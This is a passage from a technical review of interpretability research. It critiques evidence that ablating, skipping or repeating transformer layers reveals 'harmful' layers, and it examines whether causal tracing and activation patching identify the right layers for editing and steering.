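The rule counts any increase in accuracy as harm, even one more correct answer. Vashistha and colleagues report no significance test. On the 500 manual questions, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. If the test covered all 2,614 cases, the standard error would be about 0.8 points.

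These figures treat the two accuracies as if they came from different questions. A paired comparison is better, because the intact and the ablated model answer the same ones. Let $b$ be the number of wrong answers that the ablation corrects and $c$ the number of right answers that it spoils. Then

$$A_\ell - A_0 = \frac{b-c}{500}$$

If the ablation is equally likely to correct or to spoil an answer, $b-c$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b+c}$. With 40 changed answers, that is 6.3 answers, or 1.3 points of accuracy. For one layer chosen in advance, a rise must be about 2.5 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. For a search over 32 layers, the threshold rises to about 4 points with a simple correction for the number of tests. The questions come from only 77 seed conversations, so related questions are likely to change together and the true uncertainty is larger.

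Without a threshold of this kind, the rule would label some layers harmful even in a model that had no harmful layers. If every ablation changed some answers at random, accuracy would rise for about half the layers and fall for the rest. Some of the seven layers labeled harmful may really be harmful, but we can't tell which. The test does give some evidence that Phi-3.5 doesn't need any single one of these seven MLPs for this task, since accuracy didn't fall when each was ablated.

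### Do harmful layers contain shortcuts?

Vashistha and colleagues attribute the harm to spurious signals or shortcuts in the layers, but they don't test this explanation, and accuracy could rise for simpler reasons.

The base Phi-3.5 answers "no" to about 286 of the 500 questions, although "no" is right for only 223. Suppose an MLP adds 0.3 to the logit of "no" on every question. Zeroing it turns some narrow "no" answers into "yes". If most of those narrow answers were wrong, accuracy rises and the layer counts as harmful, even though it holds no misleading information about any conversation. Reporting accuracy separately for questions where "yes" is right and questions where "no" is right would reveal this. So would replacing the MLP's output with its average instead of zero, since the average preserves a constant push towards "no".

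An MLP can also count as harmful because of how other components respond when it is missing. In the ablation experiments on Pythia-1B, removing heads that wrote the right answer increased that answer's lead.

The Laya experiments are an example of a direct test for a shortcut. After Khan and colleagues moved the names to other descriptions, a fine-tuned version of the model chose the option with the right name instead of the right description on 67% of 320 questions. When they blocked attention from each option's marker to its name in layers 14 to 17, the model followed the name on only 16% of the questions, while its accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. On two question types that they hadn't used to choose the layers, the share of questions where the model followed the name fell from 75% to 19%.

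That experiment defines the shortcut in advance, uses questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and checks that ordinary accuracy does not drop. An equivalent experiment on PragWorld would need a specific suspected shortcut, such as answering from the form of the question alone. Ablating a harmful layer should then improve accuracy mainly on questions where that shortcut fails.

### Training with layer penalties

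Vashistha and colleagues use the labels to design two additions to ordinary fine-tuning. With $U$ for the set of useful layers, $H$ for the harmful ones, $h_\ell$ for the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ and $y$ for the right answer, the training loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\alpha}{|U|}\sum_{\ell\in U}\text{CE}\big(f_\ell(h_\ell),\,y\big) + \frac{\beta}{|H|}\sum_{\ell\in H}\|h_\ell\|^2$$

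The first term is the usual loss on the model's answer. The second, Useful Layer Amplification, trains a small classifier $f_\ell$ to predict the answer from each useful MLP's output, and trains the model to make that prediction easier. The third, Harmful Layer Suppression, penalises large outputs from the harmful MLPs. The PragWorld study tested the second and third terms separately, each with a weight of 0.001.

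In Phi-3.5, the PragWorld study amplified layers 2 and 9 and, in a separate run, suppressed layers 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31. These are only some of the layers it had labelled. In Qwen2.5-7B, it either amplified layers 0, 3 and 13 or suppressed layers 5, 15, 19 and 20. The study then repeated the ablation test on the tuned models. For Phi with amplification and for Qwen with either amplification or suppression, it reports that zeroing any single MLP now lowered accuracy, so no layer still counted as harmful. It concludes that the training reduced the effect of the harmful layers.

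In Qwen, zeroing the suppressed layers also lowered accuracy. This is odd, because if the penalty had already reduced a layer's output to almost nothing, zeroing it should barely change accuracy. Those layers must still have been contributing, and their contributions now helped. Training seems to have made the harmful layers useful rather than suppressing their output, and ordinary fine-tuning might have done the same.

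The strength of the penalty is also unclear, because Vashistha and colleagues describe it both as a mean squared activation and as a mean squared norm. If the first phrase means an average over the 3,072 entries of Phi's vectors, the penalty is 3,072 times weaker than in the formula.

As with any probe, an accurate classifier on an amplified layer doesn't show that later layers use the information. The amplified early layers also come before most of the processing that combines facts from across the conversation, so the easiest signal to learn there may be the wording of the question.

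That wording predicts the answer fairly well in the synthetic training data. Answering "yes" to questions about "some" objects and "no" to questions about "all" of them or a specific number gives the right answer for 75% of the 1,179 synthetic questions based on GRICE. GPT-3.5 got 84% right when given the conversations. A penalty that rewards an early layer for predicting the answer could therefore teach the model the kind of shortcut that the method is supposed to remove, though whether this happened is unknown.

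Vashistha and colleagues compare the accuracy of the penalised models with that of the base models, but not with that of models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the penalties work. Ordinary fine-tuning alone raised Qwen from 346 to 397 correct answers out of 500. In Phi, it added only 14 correct answers, or 2.8 points, which is about one standard error if the two results are treated as independent. It also weakened the effect of Phi's harmful layers on logical connectives and variable swaps, the two alterations for which they show results.

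A fair test would compare at least three versions of each model, trained on the same data for the same number of steps: one without a penalty, one with a penalty on the labelled layers, and one with the same penalty on randomly chosen layers. The second version would have to beat both others to show that the labels had picked out the right layers. Repeating the training with several random seeds would be especially important for Phi, where even the gain from ordinary fine-tuning is hard to distinguish from chance.

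## Removing, repeating and exchanging layers: other evidence that a layer can hurt

Vashistha and colleagues labelled a layer harmful if accuracy rose when they zeroed its MLP. Other studies reach similar-sounding conclusions from different measurements, which support three separate claims:

- A layer pushes against the right answer, meaning that its output lowers that answer's score in the intact model.
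- Accuracy rises when a researcher removes the layer.
- A layer's state from one run damages another run when a researcher copies it across.

None of these implies the others. If a layer takes 0.5 off the right answer's lead on every prompt, removing it raises accuracy only if some wrong answers were ahead by less than 0.5. In Pythia-1B, removing heads that wrote the right answer increased that answer's lead, so a gain from removal doesn't show that a component pushed against the right answer. Even in a model that works perfectly, inserting a state from the conversation in which Noah left the oranges would spoil the answer about the conversation in which he didn't.

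### Removing attention layers from vision-language models

The most extensive evidence that removing a layer can raise accuracy comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) zeroed the parameters of one attention layer at a time in the language part of such models. The zeroed attention layer then adds nothing to the residual stream, but the MLP in the same layer still runs.

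In the 32-layer model LLaVA-Next, 54.1% of the tasks in the benchmark MMMU had a layer whose removal raised accuracy by more than 5%, and in the smaller Qwen2-VL, 75.6% did. Liu and colleagues report no held-out questions for these figures, and chance alone could produce many such gains. Suppose a task has 30 questions, and removing a layer changes whether the model is right on only two of them, with gains and losses equally likely. Each removal then has a one-in-four chance of gaining both questions, which would raise accuracy by 6.7 points. If the layers are independent, the probability that at least one of 32 removals does so is above 99.9%. The reported shares are lower, presumably because many removals do real damage, but we can't tell from them how many of the gains are real.

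Zeroing MLPs gave no comparable gains. It made accuracy collapse on every task when done in the early layers or the last layer, and made little difference in most middle layers. This does not fit well with PragWorld's finding of harmful MLPs, although the models and tasks differ.

To test the gains on new questions, Liu and colleagues built a procedure called TaLo. Using 10, 15 or 20 questions with known answers from a task, it removes each attention layer in turn and selects the one whose removal raises accuracy most. If layers tie, it adds more questions, and if the tie persists, it selects the highest tied layer. It then measures accuracy on separate questions with that layer removed. Averaged over ten tasks, accuracy changed by +2.7 to +5.4 points for LLaVA-Next, depending on how many questions TaLo used to choose the layer, and by −0.3 to +1.7 points for Qwen2-VL.

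Qwen2-VL had the largest gain, 16.6 points on map questions. The published percentages fit a test set of 42 questions, so this is seven more right answers. The model gained these when TaLo chose the layer from 15 questions, but it gained only one answer with 10 questions and none with 20. The unmodified model's score on map questions differed by 12 points between these settings, more than almost all the gains in the study.

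The choice of tasks may also have inflated the averages. Liu and colleagues focused on tasks where the models did poorly, reasoning that TaLo can't help where every removal lowers accuracy. If they picked those tasks using the removal results, testing on separate questions removes the bias from choosing the layer but not the bias from choosing the tasks. When they applied TaLo to all six categories of the MMStar benchmark, LLaVA-Next gained only 0.3 points on average.

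The gain also depends on how one disables the layer. Setting all of an attention layer's weights to the same small value, instead of zero, turned the average gain on MMStar into a loss of 0.5 points. In the instance reasoning category, a gain of 3.8 points became a loss of 2.8.

The evidence that different tasks depend on different layers is better. Liu and colleagues measured how removing each layer changed accuracy on nearly 100 tasks, then compared the tasks' profiles. Tasks that involve arithmetic had similar profiles, as did tasks on astronomy, chemistry and scientific reasoning. Chance wouldn't produce this grouping unless the tasks shared questions. But the profiles include losses as well as gains, so two tasks may look alike because they need the same layers, not because the same layers harm both. Profiles for the same task also differed considerably between models, so the effect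 of removing a layer in one model is a poor guide to the effect of removing the same-numbered layer in another.

When the researchers redrew the selection questions 50 times, TaLo kept choosing from a narrow range of layers, and the range differed between maths and instance reasoning. This suggests that the layers really differ, although always breaking ties in favour of the highest layer would also make the choices more uniform.

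### Skipping and repeating blocks

In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) removed layers and also ran layers twice. Their first experiment used Qwen3-8B, whose 36 layers they number from 0. They either skipped each block of consecutive layers or ran it twice in a row. They measured accuracy on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

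Accuracy collapsed when the skipped or repeated block included layers from both before and after layer 6. Skipping layers after layer 25 lowered accuracy only slightly. Repeating some blocks between layers 6 and 25 raised accuracy, and repeating layers 18–22 gave the best result.

A separate measurement supports the boundary at layer 6. In *No Free Swap*, removing that layer from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 73.9%, while removing layer 17 raised it by only 2.5%. The boundary at layer 25 is less certain. On 2,800 MMLU-Pro questions, Westerhoff and colleagues later found that skipping layers 28–31 lowered accuracy from 43.9% to 27.2%, while skipping layers 32–35 left it almost unchanged at 43.5%.

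A second pass through layers 18–22 helped on these questions, but that isn't evidence that any layer hurts. The gain is also the best result from a sweep over as many as 666 blocks, and it wasn't confirmed on separate questions.

For each maths problem, the main experiment searched for a combination of layer skips and repeats, called a program, that gave the right answer. On the easiest of five levels, the unmodified Qwen3-8B solved 48.6% of the problems. The share rose to 66.7% when also counting problems solved by some program that only skips layers, and to 88.5% when programs could repeat layers too. So for about 18% of the problems, removing layers turned a wrong answer into a right one. But the search tried about 200 programs per problem and used the correct answer to recognise a success. Extra attempts help even without changing the layers. On the test problems, taking five random samples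 from the unmodified model raised the share with at least one right answer from 48.2% to 54.0%.

The layers in these programs are often not harmful individually. Among programs that corrected a wrong answer with at least two edits, undoing a single edit made the answer wrong again 45% to 67% of the time, depending on the model.

Almost all of the advantage disappears if every problem has to use the same program. Westerhoff and colleagues chose one program per level on training and validation problems and tested it on 500 others. For Qwen3-8B, the change ranged from −2.9 to +1.5 points across the five levels.

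Of six models, only Qwen3-32B gained clearly, and it did so because answers were limited to 50 tokens. On the hardest level, the unmodified model ran out of tokens before answering on 75% of the problems, because it often started to reason first. The chosen program made it answer immediately, which raised accuracy from 5.6% to 12.6%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the unmodified model reached 37.0%.

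The wording of the prompt mattered too. One prompt asked for the answer in a box and used the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder, which Qwen3-8B often copied. Qwen2.5-3B almost never produced a box. Adding one worked example, 1+1, fixed both problems. The table shows accuracy on the easiest level of a second set of problems. For each change shown, the researchers ran one of three searches, then used separate problems to choose a program for that prompt.

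| Model | Prompt | Unmodified model | Change with the chosen program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | instruction only | 0.9% | +34.3, +43.0, +38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | with worked example | 54.2% | −3.7, −2.3, −3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | instruction only | 42.8% | +9.4, +6.7, +8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | with worked example | 65.8% | −4.4, −4.6, −1.6 |

With the first prompt, the program raised Qwen2.5-3B's maths score by about 40 points, mostly by repairing the answer format. The result from that prompt alone therefore overstates how much the normal order of layers holds back the model's maths.

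Removing layers can correct some of a model's answers on MMLU-Pro by making it favor one answer letter. Skipping layers 20–23 made Qwen3-8B answer C on 76% of the questions. Its accuracy fell to 13.1%, but it got 124 questions right that it had previously got wrong. To test how common such corrections were, Westerhoff and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 6,866 questions that some program had corrected. The programs' accuracy on these questions fell from 94.2% to 17.7%.

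They compare this with the unmodified model, whose accuracy on the whole benchmark fell only from 42.2% to 41.9%. That comparison favors the unmodified model too much, because the 6,866 questions were ones where the program had already succeeded. A fairer comparison uses only questions the unmodified model had answered correctly. After shuffling, it still got 70% of those right. That is far above 17.7%, though some of the gap may be because the corrected questions were harder.

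### The same layers after obedience and disobedience

*Semantic Gravity Wells* is relevant to the other two claims, that a layer pushes against the right answer and that a state from one run damages another. It gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and told the model not to use that word. The model's most probable answer contained the forbidden word on 624 prompts.

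The last MLP raised the forbidden word's logit whether or not the model obeyed. On prompts where the word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction, the MLP added 9.7 to the logit when the model obeyed and 12.4 when it didn't. The last attention layer lowered the logit by 1.2 and 0.8 respectively. The MLP therefore works against the right answer here, but only because of the instruction. Without it, the task requires raising the logit of "Paris". These figures cover only the forbidden word, so some of the increase may be shared equally by other candidate words.

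Patching the residual stream hurt or helped depending on whether the model had obeyed the instruction. Copying in the late state from the run without the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 (at layer 27) where the model had obeyed, but lowered it by up to 0.15 where it had disobeyed.

Layer 27 is the last layer, so patching it reproduces the output of the run without the instruction. The 0.38 is therefore the amount by which the instruction had lowered the word's probability in those runs, whichever layers were responsible. In the disobedient runs, the last-layer effect is negative because the instruction had, on average, made the forbidden word more likely.

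That average depends on which prompts are in the sample. The patching experiment used 250 prompts, spread evenly over five ranges of the word's original probability. In the full set, the word was originally very likely in 438 of the 624 failures, and the instruction lowered its probability in these by 0.19 on average. A last-layer patch should therefore raise the probability for this group, although these are also failures. In the 62 failures where the word was originally unlikely, the instruction raised its probability by 0.41.

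So a layer's state can help or hurt, depending on the prompt and the run it came from. The experiment didn't remove any layers, so it doesn't show whether removing any of them would make the model obey more often.

### Redundancy depends on the test

Researchers who want to make models smaller need to find layers that a model can do without, though such layers are not necessarily harmful. *No Free Swap* compares two tests of whether layers are redundant. Replacement overwrites one layer's weights with another's, so the second layer's computation runs twice and the first's doesn't run at all. Interchange swaps the two layers' positions, so both still run. Each test measures how much the model's output distribution changes. A small change under replacement suggests that one layer can substitute for the other, while a small change under interchange suggests that their order hardly matters.

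The paper then removed the three layers that each test rated as safest and measured the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Layers chosen by | Removed from Qwen3-8B | Rise | Removed from Llama-3.1-8B | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3% |
| Replacement | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% | 9, 10, 11 | 39.1% |
| Random choice | 10, 20, 25 | 17.2% | 14, 19, 22 | 40.4% |

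In Qwen3-8B, interchange led to a much better choice of layers to remove. Perplexity rose by 10.2%, but this is the lower of two results, and another way of choosing layers from the same scores gave a rise of 15.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests led to completely different choices of layers but almost the same result, and neither did better than one random choice. Choosing the layers that change the residual stream least did far worse in Llama, where removing layers 2, 3 and 5 raised perplexity by 490%.

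The effect of removing layers also depends on how the model was trained. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) skipped layers whose input and output pointed in nearly the same direction. LLaDA, a diffusion model trained to restore missing words throughout a text, kept 94% of its score on school maths problems without six of its layers. Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained to predict the next word, kept 82% without two layers and 42% without four.

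All the removals that *No Free Swap* reports for these two models raised perplexity. In Qwen3-8B, three selection methods agreed that layer 17 was the safest to remove, yet removing it still raised perplexity by 2.5%. If some layer were harmful for text in general, removing it should have lowered perplexity. The gains on particular tasks therefore probably come from removing layers that are useful elsewhere.

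### Choosing among dozens of layers

The best of many noisy scores is usually too high, and it tends to fall when someone measures it again. This is known as regression to the mean. Let $\theta$ be the true change in accuracy from removing a layer and $\hat\theta$ the measured change. Suppose the true changes are normally distributed across layers with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the measurement adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected true change is then

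$$E[\theta \mid \hat\theta] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat\theta-\mu)$$

For example, take a test of 200 questions where removing a layer changes whether the model is right on 40 of them. As in the PragWorld example with 40 changed answers, the noise is about 6.3 answers, which here is 3.2 points. Suppose the typical removal costs 2 points and the true changes have a standard deviation of 2 points. A layer with a measured gain of 5 points then has an expected true gain of

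$$-2 + \frac{4}{4+10}\times 7 = 0$$

Such a layer is easy to find, since the best of 32 layers would have a measured gain of nearly 6 points on average. With 2,000 questions and the same proportion of changed answers, a layer with a measured gain of 5 points would have an expected true gain of 3.6 points.

Testing the chosen layer on new questions removes this bias, provided that those questions were not used to make any of the choices, including the task, the way of disabling the layer and the number of layers to remove.

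Testing on new questions doesn't reveal a flaw they share with the old ones. Westerhoff and colleagues chose the programs for Qwen2.5-3B using problems separate from the test set, but the gain of about 40 points still appeared on the test set because both sets used the same faulty prompt. The cause became clear only when the prompt was changed.

### What would justify calling a layer harmful?

A researcher who calls a layer harmful for one task and one prompt should show that removing it raises accuracy on new questions by more than a simple control does. Removal may only shift the model towards answering "C" or "yes", so a natural control is to add a constant to each answer's score, fitted on the questions used to choose the layer. Westerhoff and colleagues ran a similar check on MMLU-Pro. For 62.5% of the test questions, the unmodified model or at least one of four block-skipping programs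 gave the right answer. Replacing the four programs with the fixed answers A, B, C and D raised this share to 62.8%.

A claim about the task as a whole is justified only if the gain also holds under other prompt wordings, answer orders and token limits. For PragWorld, that would mean rephrasing the yes/no questions, some of them so that the correct answer flips, and checking that the same layers still lower accuracy.

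To call a layer harmful without naming a task, we would need to show that removing it helps, or at least does no damage, on ordinary text and on a range of tasks that weren't used to choose it. None of these studies found such a layer. Liu and colleagues suggest that one may be hard to find because training on many tasks may make each layer a compromise that works well on average but interferes with a few tasks. They haven't tested this, but it would fit the finding that removing a layer can improve results on some tasks and worsen them on general text. The layer would then resemble the negative head in GPT-2 Medium, which corrected errors or did little depending on which words it attended to.

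## Tests of whether located layers are the right place to intervene

Researchers often look for important layers so that they can change the model there. Methods for editing facts, PragWorld's layer penalties and some forms of steering (adding a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour) all rely on this idea. But patching inserts a state the model produced on another prompt, whereas an edit or a steering vector can create a state the model never produces by itself. A layer where patching has a large effect may therefore not be the best place to edit or steer.

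### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose a layer for their editing method, ROME, which changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to the weights of one MLP. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing identifies good layers for editing.

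They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, such as the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located. For each fact and each of nine layers, they restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLPs in a run with a noised subject, and recorded how much of the right answer's probability returned. They also used ROME at that layer to make the model give a false answer, such as Sweden. With $P$ for the false answer's probability, the edit's score was

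$$\frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

If tracing identified the right layer to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

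A ceiling effect may explain part of this result. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods and five goals, including erasing the true answer and strengthening it. The layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average in these experiments, and adding the tracing results still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing helped most when the edit resembled the tracing experiment, with a noised subject in the prompt and the true answer as the target.

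Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which states carry information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the output. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from many others. This would explain why editing works at layers where tracing finds little, without implying that the tracing result is wrong. Tracing also helped with the coarser choice of which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there than at other tokens.

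### An edit can work in many places

A successful edit at a located component is weak evidence that the location is right unless edits elsewhere fail. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Wang and Veitch used probes to select the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to each of these heads made the model's answers more truthful, but the same procedure did much worse on random sets of 16 heads.

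They then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to favour true answers. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. Of 24 heads drawn at random and edited individually, five matched the fine-tuned model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

The experiment shows that the comparison depends on the intervention, but not that patching is a bad way to choose heads, because these heads were chosen with probes. The fixed vectors came from the same activations as the probes. At a head where the probe does poorly, the vector may be mostly noise, which would give the selected heads an advantage.

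Changing the answer may also be too easy a test. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared edits to components that look up facts with edits to components chosen mainly because they preserve the model's outputs. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the prompt or answer format changed, resisted attempts to retrain the removed information, and had fewer side effects. Location can therefore affect how robust an edit is, even if many locations give the same immediate result.

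Patching can point to layers downstream of the weights that training needs to change. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, changes judgments about whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. For two models with checkpoints from each training stage, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another and traced the change to weights in the early layers. Patching hidden states between checkpoints, however, transferred the change from the middle layers onward, at the positions after the text. *Weight Patching* likewise distinguishes the weights that produce a signal from the activations that then carry it.

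In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), copying a single state at layer 26 from a trained model into its base model recovered 78% of the accuracy gained in training. The test used only prompts where the base model gave a suggested wrong answer and the trained model didn't. A state at that depth may already contain the corrected answer, so the result doesn't show that layer 26 is the right layer to train.

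### Do patching peaks match the best steering layers?

A function vector is an activation vector that induces a task, such as naming a country's capital, without worked examples in the prompt. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied these vectors across 12 tasks and six models. Nadaf computed them by averaging the last token's states on prompts with examples and subtracting the average on prompts without them. To patch, Nadaf swapped residual-stream states between runs steered with a vector from the right prompt template and runs steered with one from a wrong template.

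| Model | Mean recovery | Layers with peak recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.275 | 12–18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.295 | 24–32 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 0.207 | 22–36 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.101 | 22–36 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.220 | 14–22 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.177 | 14–22 |

Average recovery across all layers is low, but it can be low even when recovery is high at a few layers. If patching restored every answer at 5 of 32 layers and none at the rest, the mean would be 0.16. For tasks such as plurals and past tenses, recovery reached 1.0 at particular layers in most of the models.

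Nadaf reports that the layers where recovery peaks overlap substantially with the best steering layers, but the paper's figures are hard to reconcile with this. It places the best steering layers at 2 to 8. For capitals in the instruction-tuned Llama, the best steering layer averaged 5.2, while recovery peaked at layers 24 to 32. A substantial overlap would support choosing steering layers by patching.

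The design itself may also produce some of the agreement. If two runs share a prompt and differ only in the vector added at one layer, all their states before that layer are identical. Patching those states changes nothing, so recovery can begin only at the layer where the vector is added. Recovery also did not track steering success across models. The instruction-tuned Gemma had the lowest recovery, although steering was more accurate in it than in the Llama models.

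Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested steering more broadly in *Steering off Course* (2025), on up to 36 models from 14 families. They built function vectors from attention heads ranked by patching, then tried adding each vector at every layer. They also tested task vectors, which replace the whole state at one layer, as a patch does. The table shows how often each method reached a given share of the model's accuracy with five worked examples.

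| Method | At least 50% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% of model–task pairs | 20% |
| Function vectors, tuned | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer and settings for each model and task. Even so, several model families showed no gain, and intervening had no effect at any layer in some models. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks. On the capitals task in Mistral-7B, function vectors had no effect until they included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and they kept improving up to 512. Nadaf's results are narrower, since all six models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and the patching experiment excluded tasks where steering had failed.

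Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared patching and steering at the same layer in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* Their prompts contained ten worked examples with shuffled answers, so "dog" might be paired with the Spanish word for "cat". The function vector had to restore the right task. They chose a layer and strength where steering worked well on calibration data, then tested 64 new prompts. The layer was block 7 for past tenses in a Qwen model and block 8 for Spanish translation in a Llama model.

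The reference intervention replaced the last token's state at the chosen layer and every later layer with states from a correctly paired prompt, which reproduces that prompt's answer. Patching the chosen layer alone gave less than 2% of the reference effect. Steering gave 54% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' states. When the vectors were scaled to the length of that difference, steering had about as little effect as patching the chosen layer alone.

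A search by single-layer patching would therefore have missed layers where steering works well. One possible reason is that later layers can still read the shuffled examples from other positions. The influence of those examples would outweigh a change of ordinary size, but perhaps not one dozens of times larger. Large vectors may also work for reasons unrelated to the task. Llama responded selectively to the task's own direction, but Qwen also responded to vectors of the same length in several other directions.

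### Layers that work only in combination

Searching one layer at a time implicitly assumes linearity, meaning that the effects of separate layers add up. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on instruction vectors, the states at the last token of an instruction. They gave OLMo-2 models a query, such as the name of an animal, with a filler token in place of the instruction. They then replaced the filler's state at one or two layers with an instruction vector, such as one from an instruction to say whether the animal can fly.

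On the question about flying, some of the largest improvements came from patching layers 3 and 7 together or 3 and 4 together. Patching these layers separately did much less, and the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects. Because of this interaction, a search over single layers can rank both members of the best pair too low. The later patch overwrites the earlier one at the filler token, so the earlier patch can contribute only through what other positions read from that token before the later patch.

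The size of the excess is less certain. For each task, Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested the ten pairs with the largest joint effects, which favours pairs whose joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Their main score was the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, which rises by 0.4 between tenth and second place and by 0.5 between second and first, so two equal gains in logit can look superadditive. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the same pattern in the logits, so the score can't explain all of the excess.

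A linear probe could still identify the task from these vectors with over 98% accuracy. Information can be linearly readable at every layer even when its effects don't add up across layers. Testing all pairs of layers is slow but possible. The patching experiments took about 24 hours per task on the 7-billion-parameter model.

### A represented quantity need not be the one the model uses

Intervening on a quantity that a layer represents will do little if later layers read something else from that layer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ in base $B$. With digit position $D$ counted from zero on the right, the answer is

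$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, this gives 15. One way to evaluate the formula is to compute $B^D$, then the quotient, then the remainder. Probes at the position that holds $D$ recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The models were right 99.83% of the time. Both results are consistent with the models following these steps.

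To test this, Darade and Thorat changed what the output positions read from the position of $D$, using donor prompts that differed in only one of the three inputs. If the output positions read the quotient, donors with a different $N$ or $B$ should also change the answer, but they never did. When the donor differed in $D$, the model gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. Along this route, the output positions used the digit position rather than the quotient. Much of the quotient was decodable even before training, which is another reason to distrust the probe here. The models might still compute a quotient elsewhere, but a search for the main circuit found mostly separate routes for $N$, $B$ and $D$ that met only at the output.

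Shih and colleagues give an example where the model does use the represented value. They trained a Qwen model to write out a running state as it processed a sequence of moves, then changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit had simply inserted an answer.

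Training can also change whether a model uses information it already represents. In Laubrock's study, probes classified negated statements as true or false with perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model, but several base models' answers didn't reflect this information until post-training.

### How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores localisation

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, provide common tests for localisation methods, with separate data for finding components, tuning the method and scoring it. One part of the benchmark evaluates circuits, meaning sets of components and the connections, or edges, between them. It replaces everything outside a proposed circuit $C$ with activations from a second prompt and measures the logit difference $m$. With $N$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything replaced, the circuit's faithfulness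 is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

The benchmark calculates faithfulness, $f$, for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. One score, CPR, is the area under the curve of $f$, so it rewards finding components that help performance. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so it rewards reproducing the full model's behaviour, including the effects of components that lower the right answer's score. A circuit that leaves out such components can have $f$ above 1, which raises CPR but counts as an error in CMD.

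The table gives CMD scores, where lower is better. Integrated gradients average the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

| Method, applied to edges | Name copying, GPT-2 | Name copying, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

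Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but did much worse than its approximations on Qwen. On a model built to contain a known circuit, it ranked the true edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran exact patching on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. But attribution patching, one of the approximations, also scores each edge separately, so the number of examples seems the more likely reason for the gap between the two methods.

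Another part of the benchmark involves finding the layer and features that hold a particular variable. In multiple-choice questions, the variables were the position of the right option and the letter that the model should output. In Gemma-2 2B, replacing the whole residual vector at a chosen token gave the predicted result for the letter 100% of the time at the best layer, but 61% on average across layers. For the position, the figures were 77% and 44%. Replacing only directions trained to isolate the position raised these figures to 93% and 77%. Patching the whole stream can therefore find a layer that carries the answer without separating the answer from other information in that layer.

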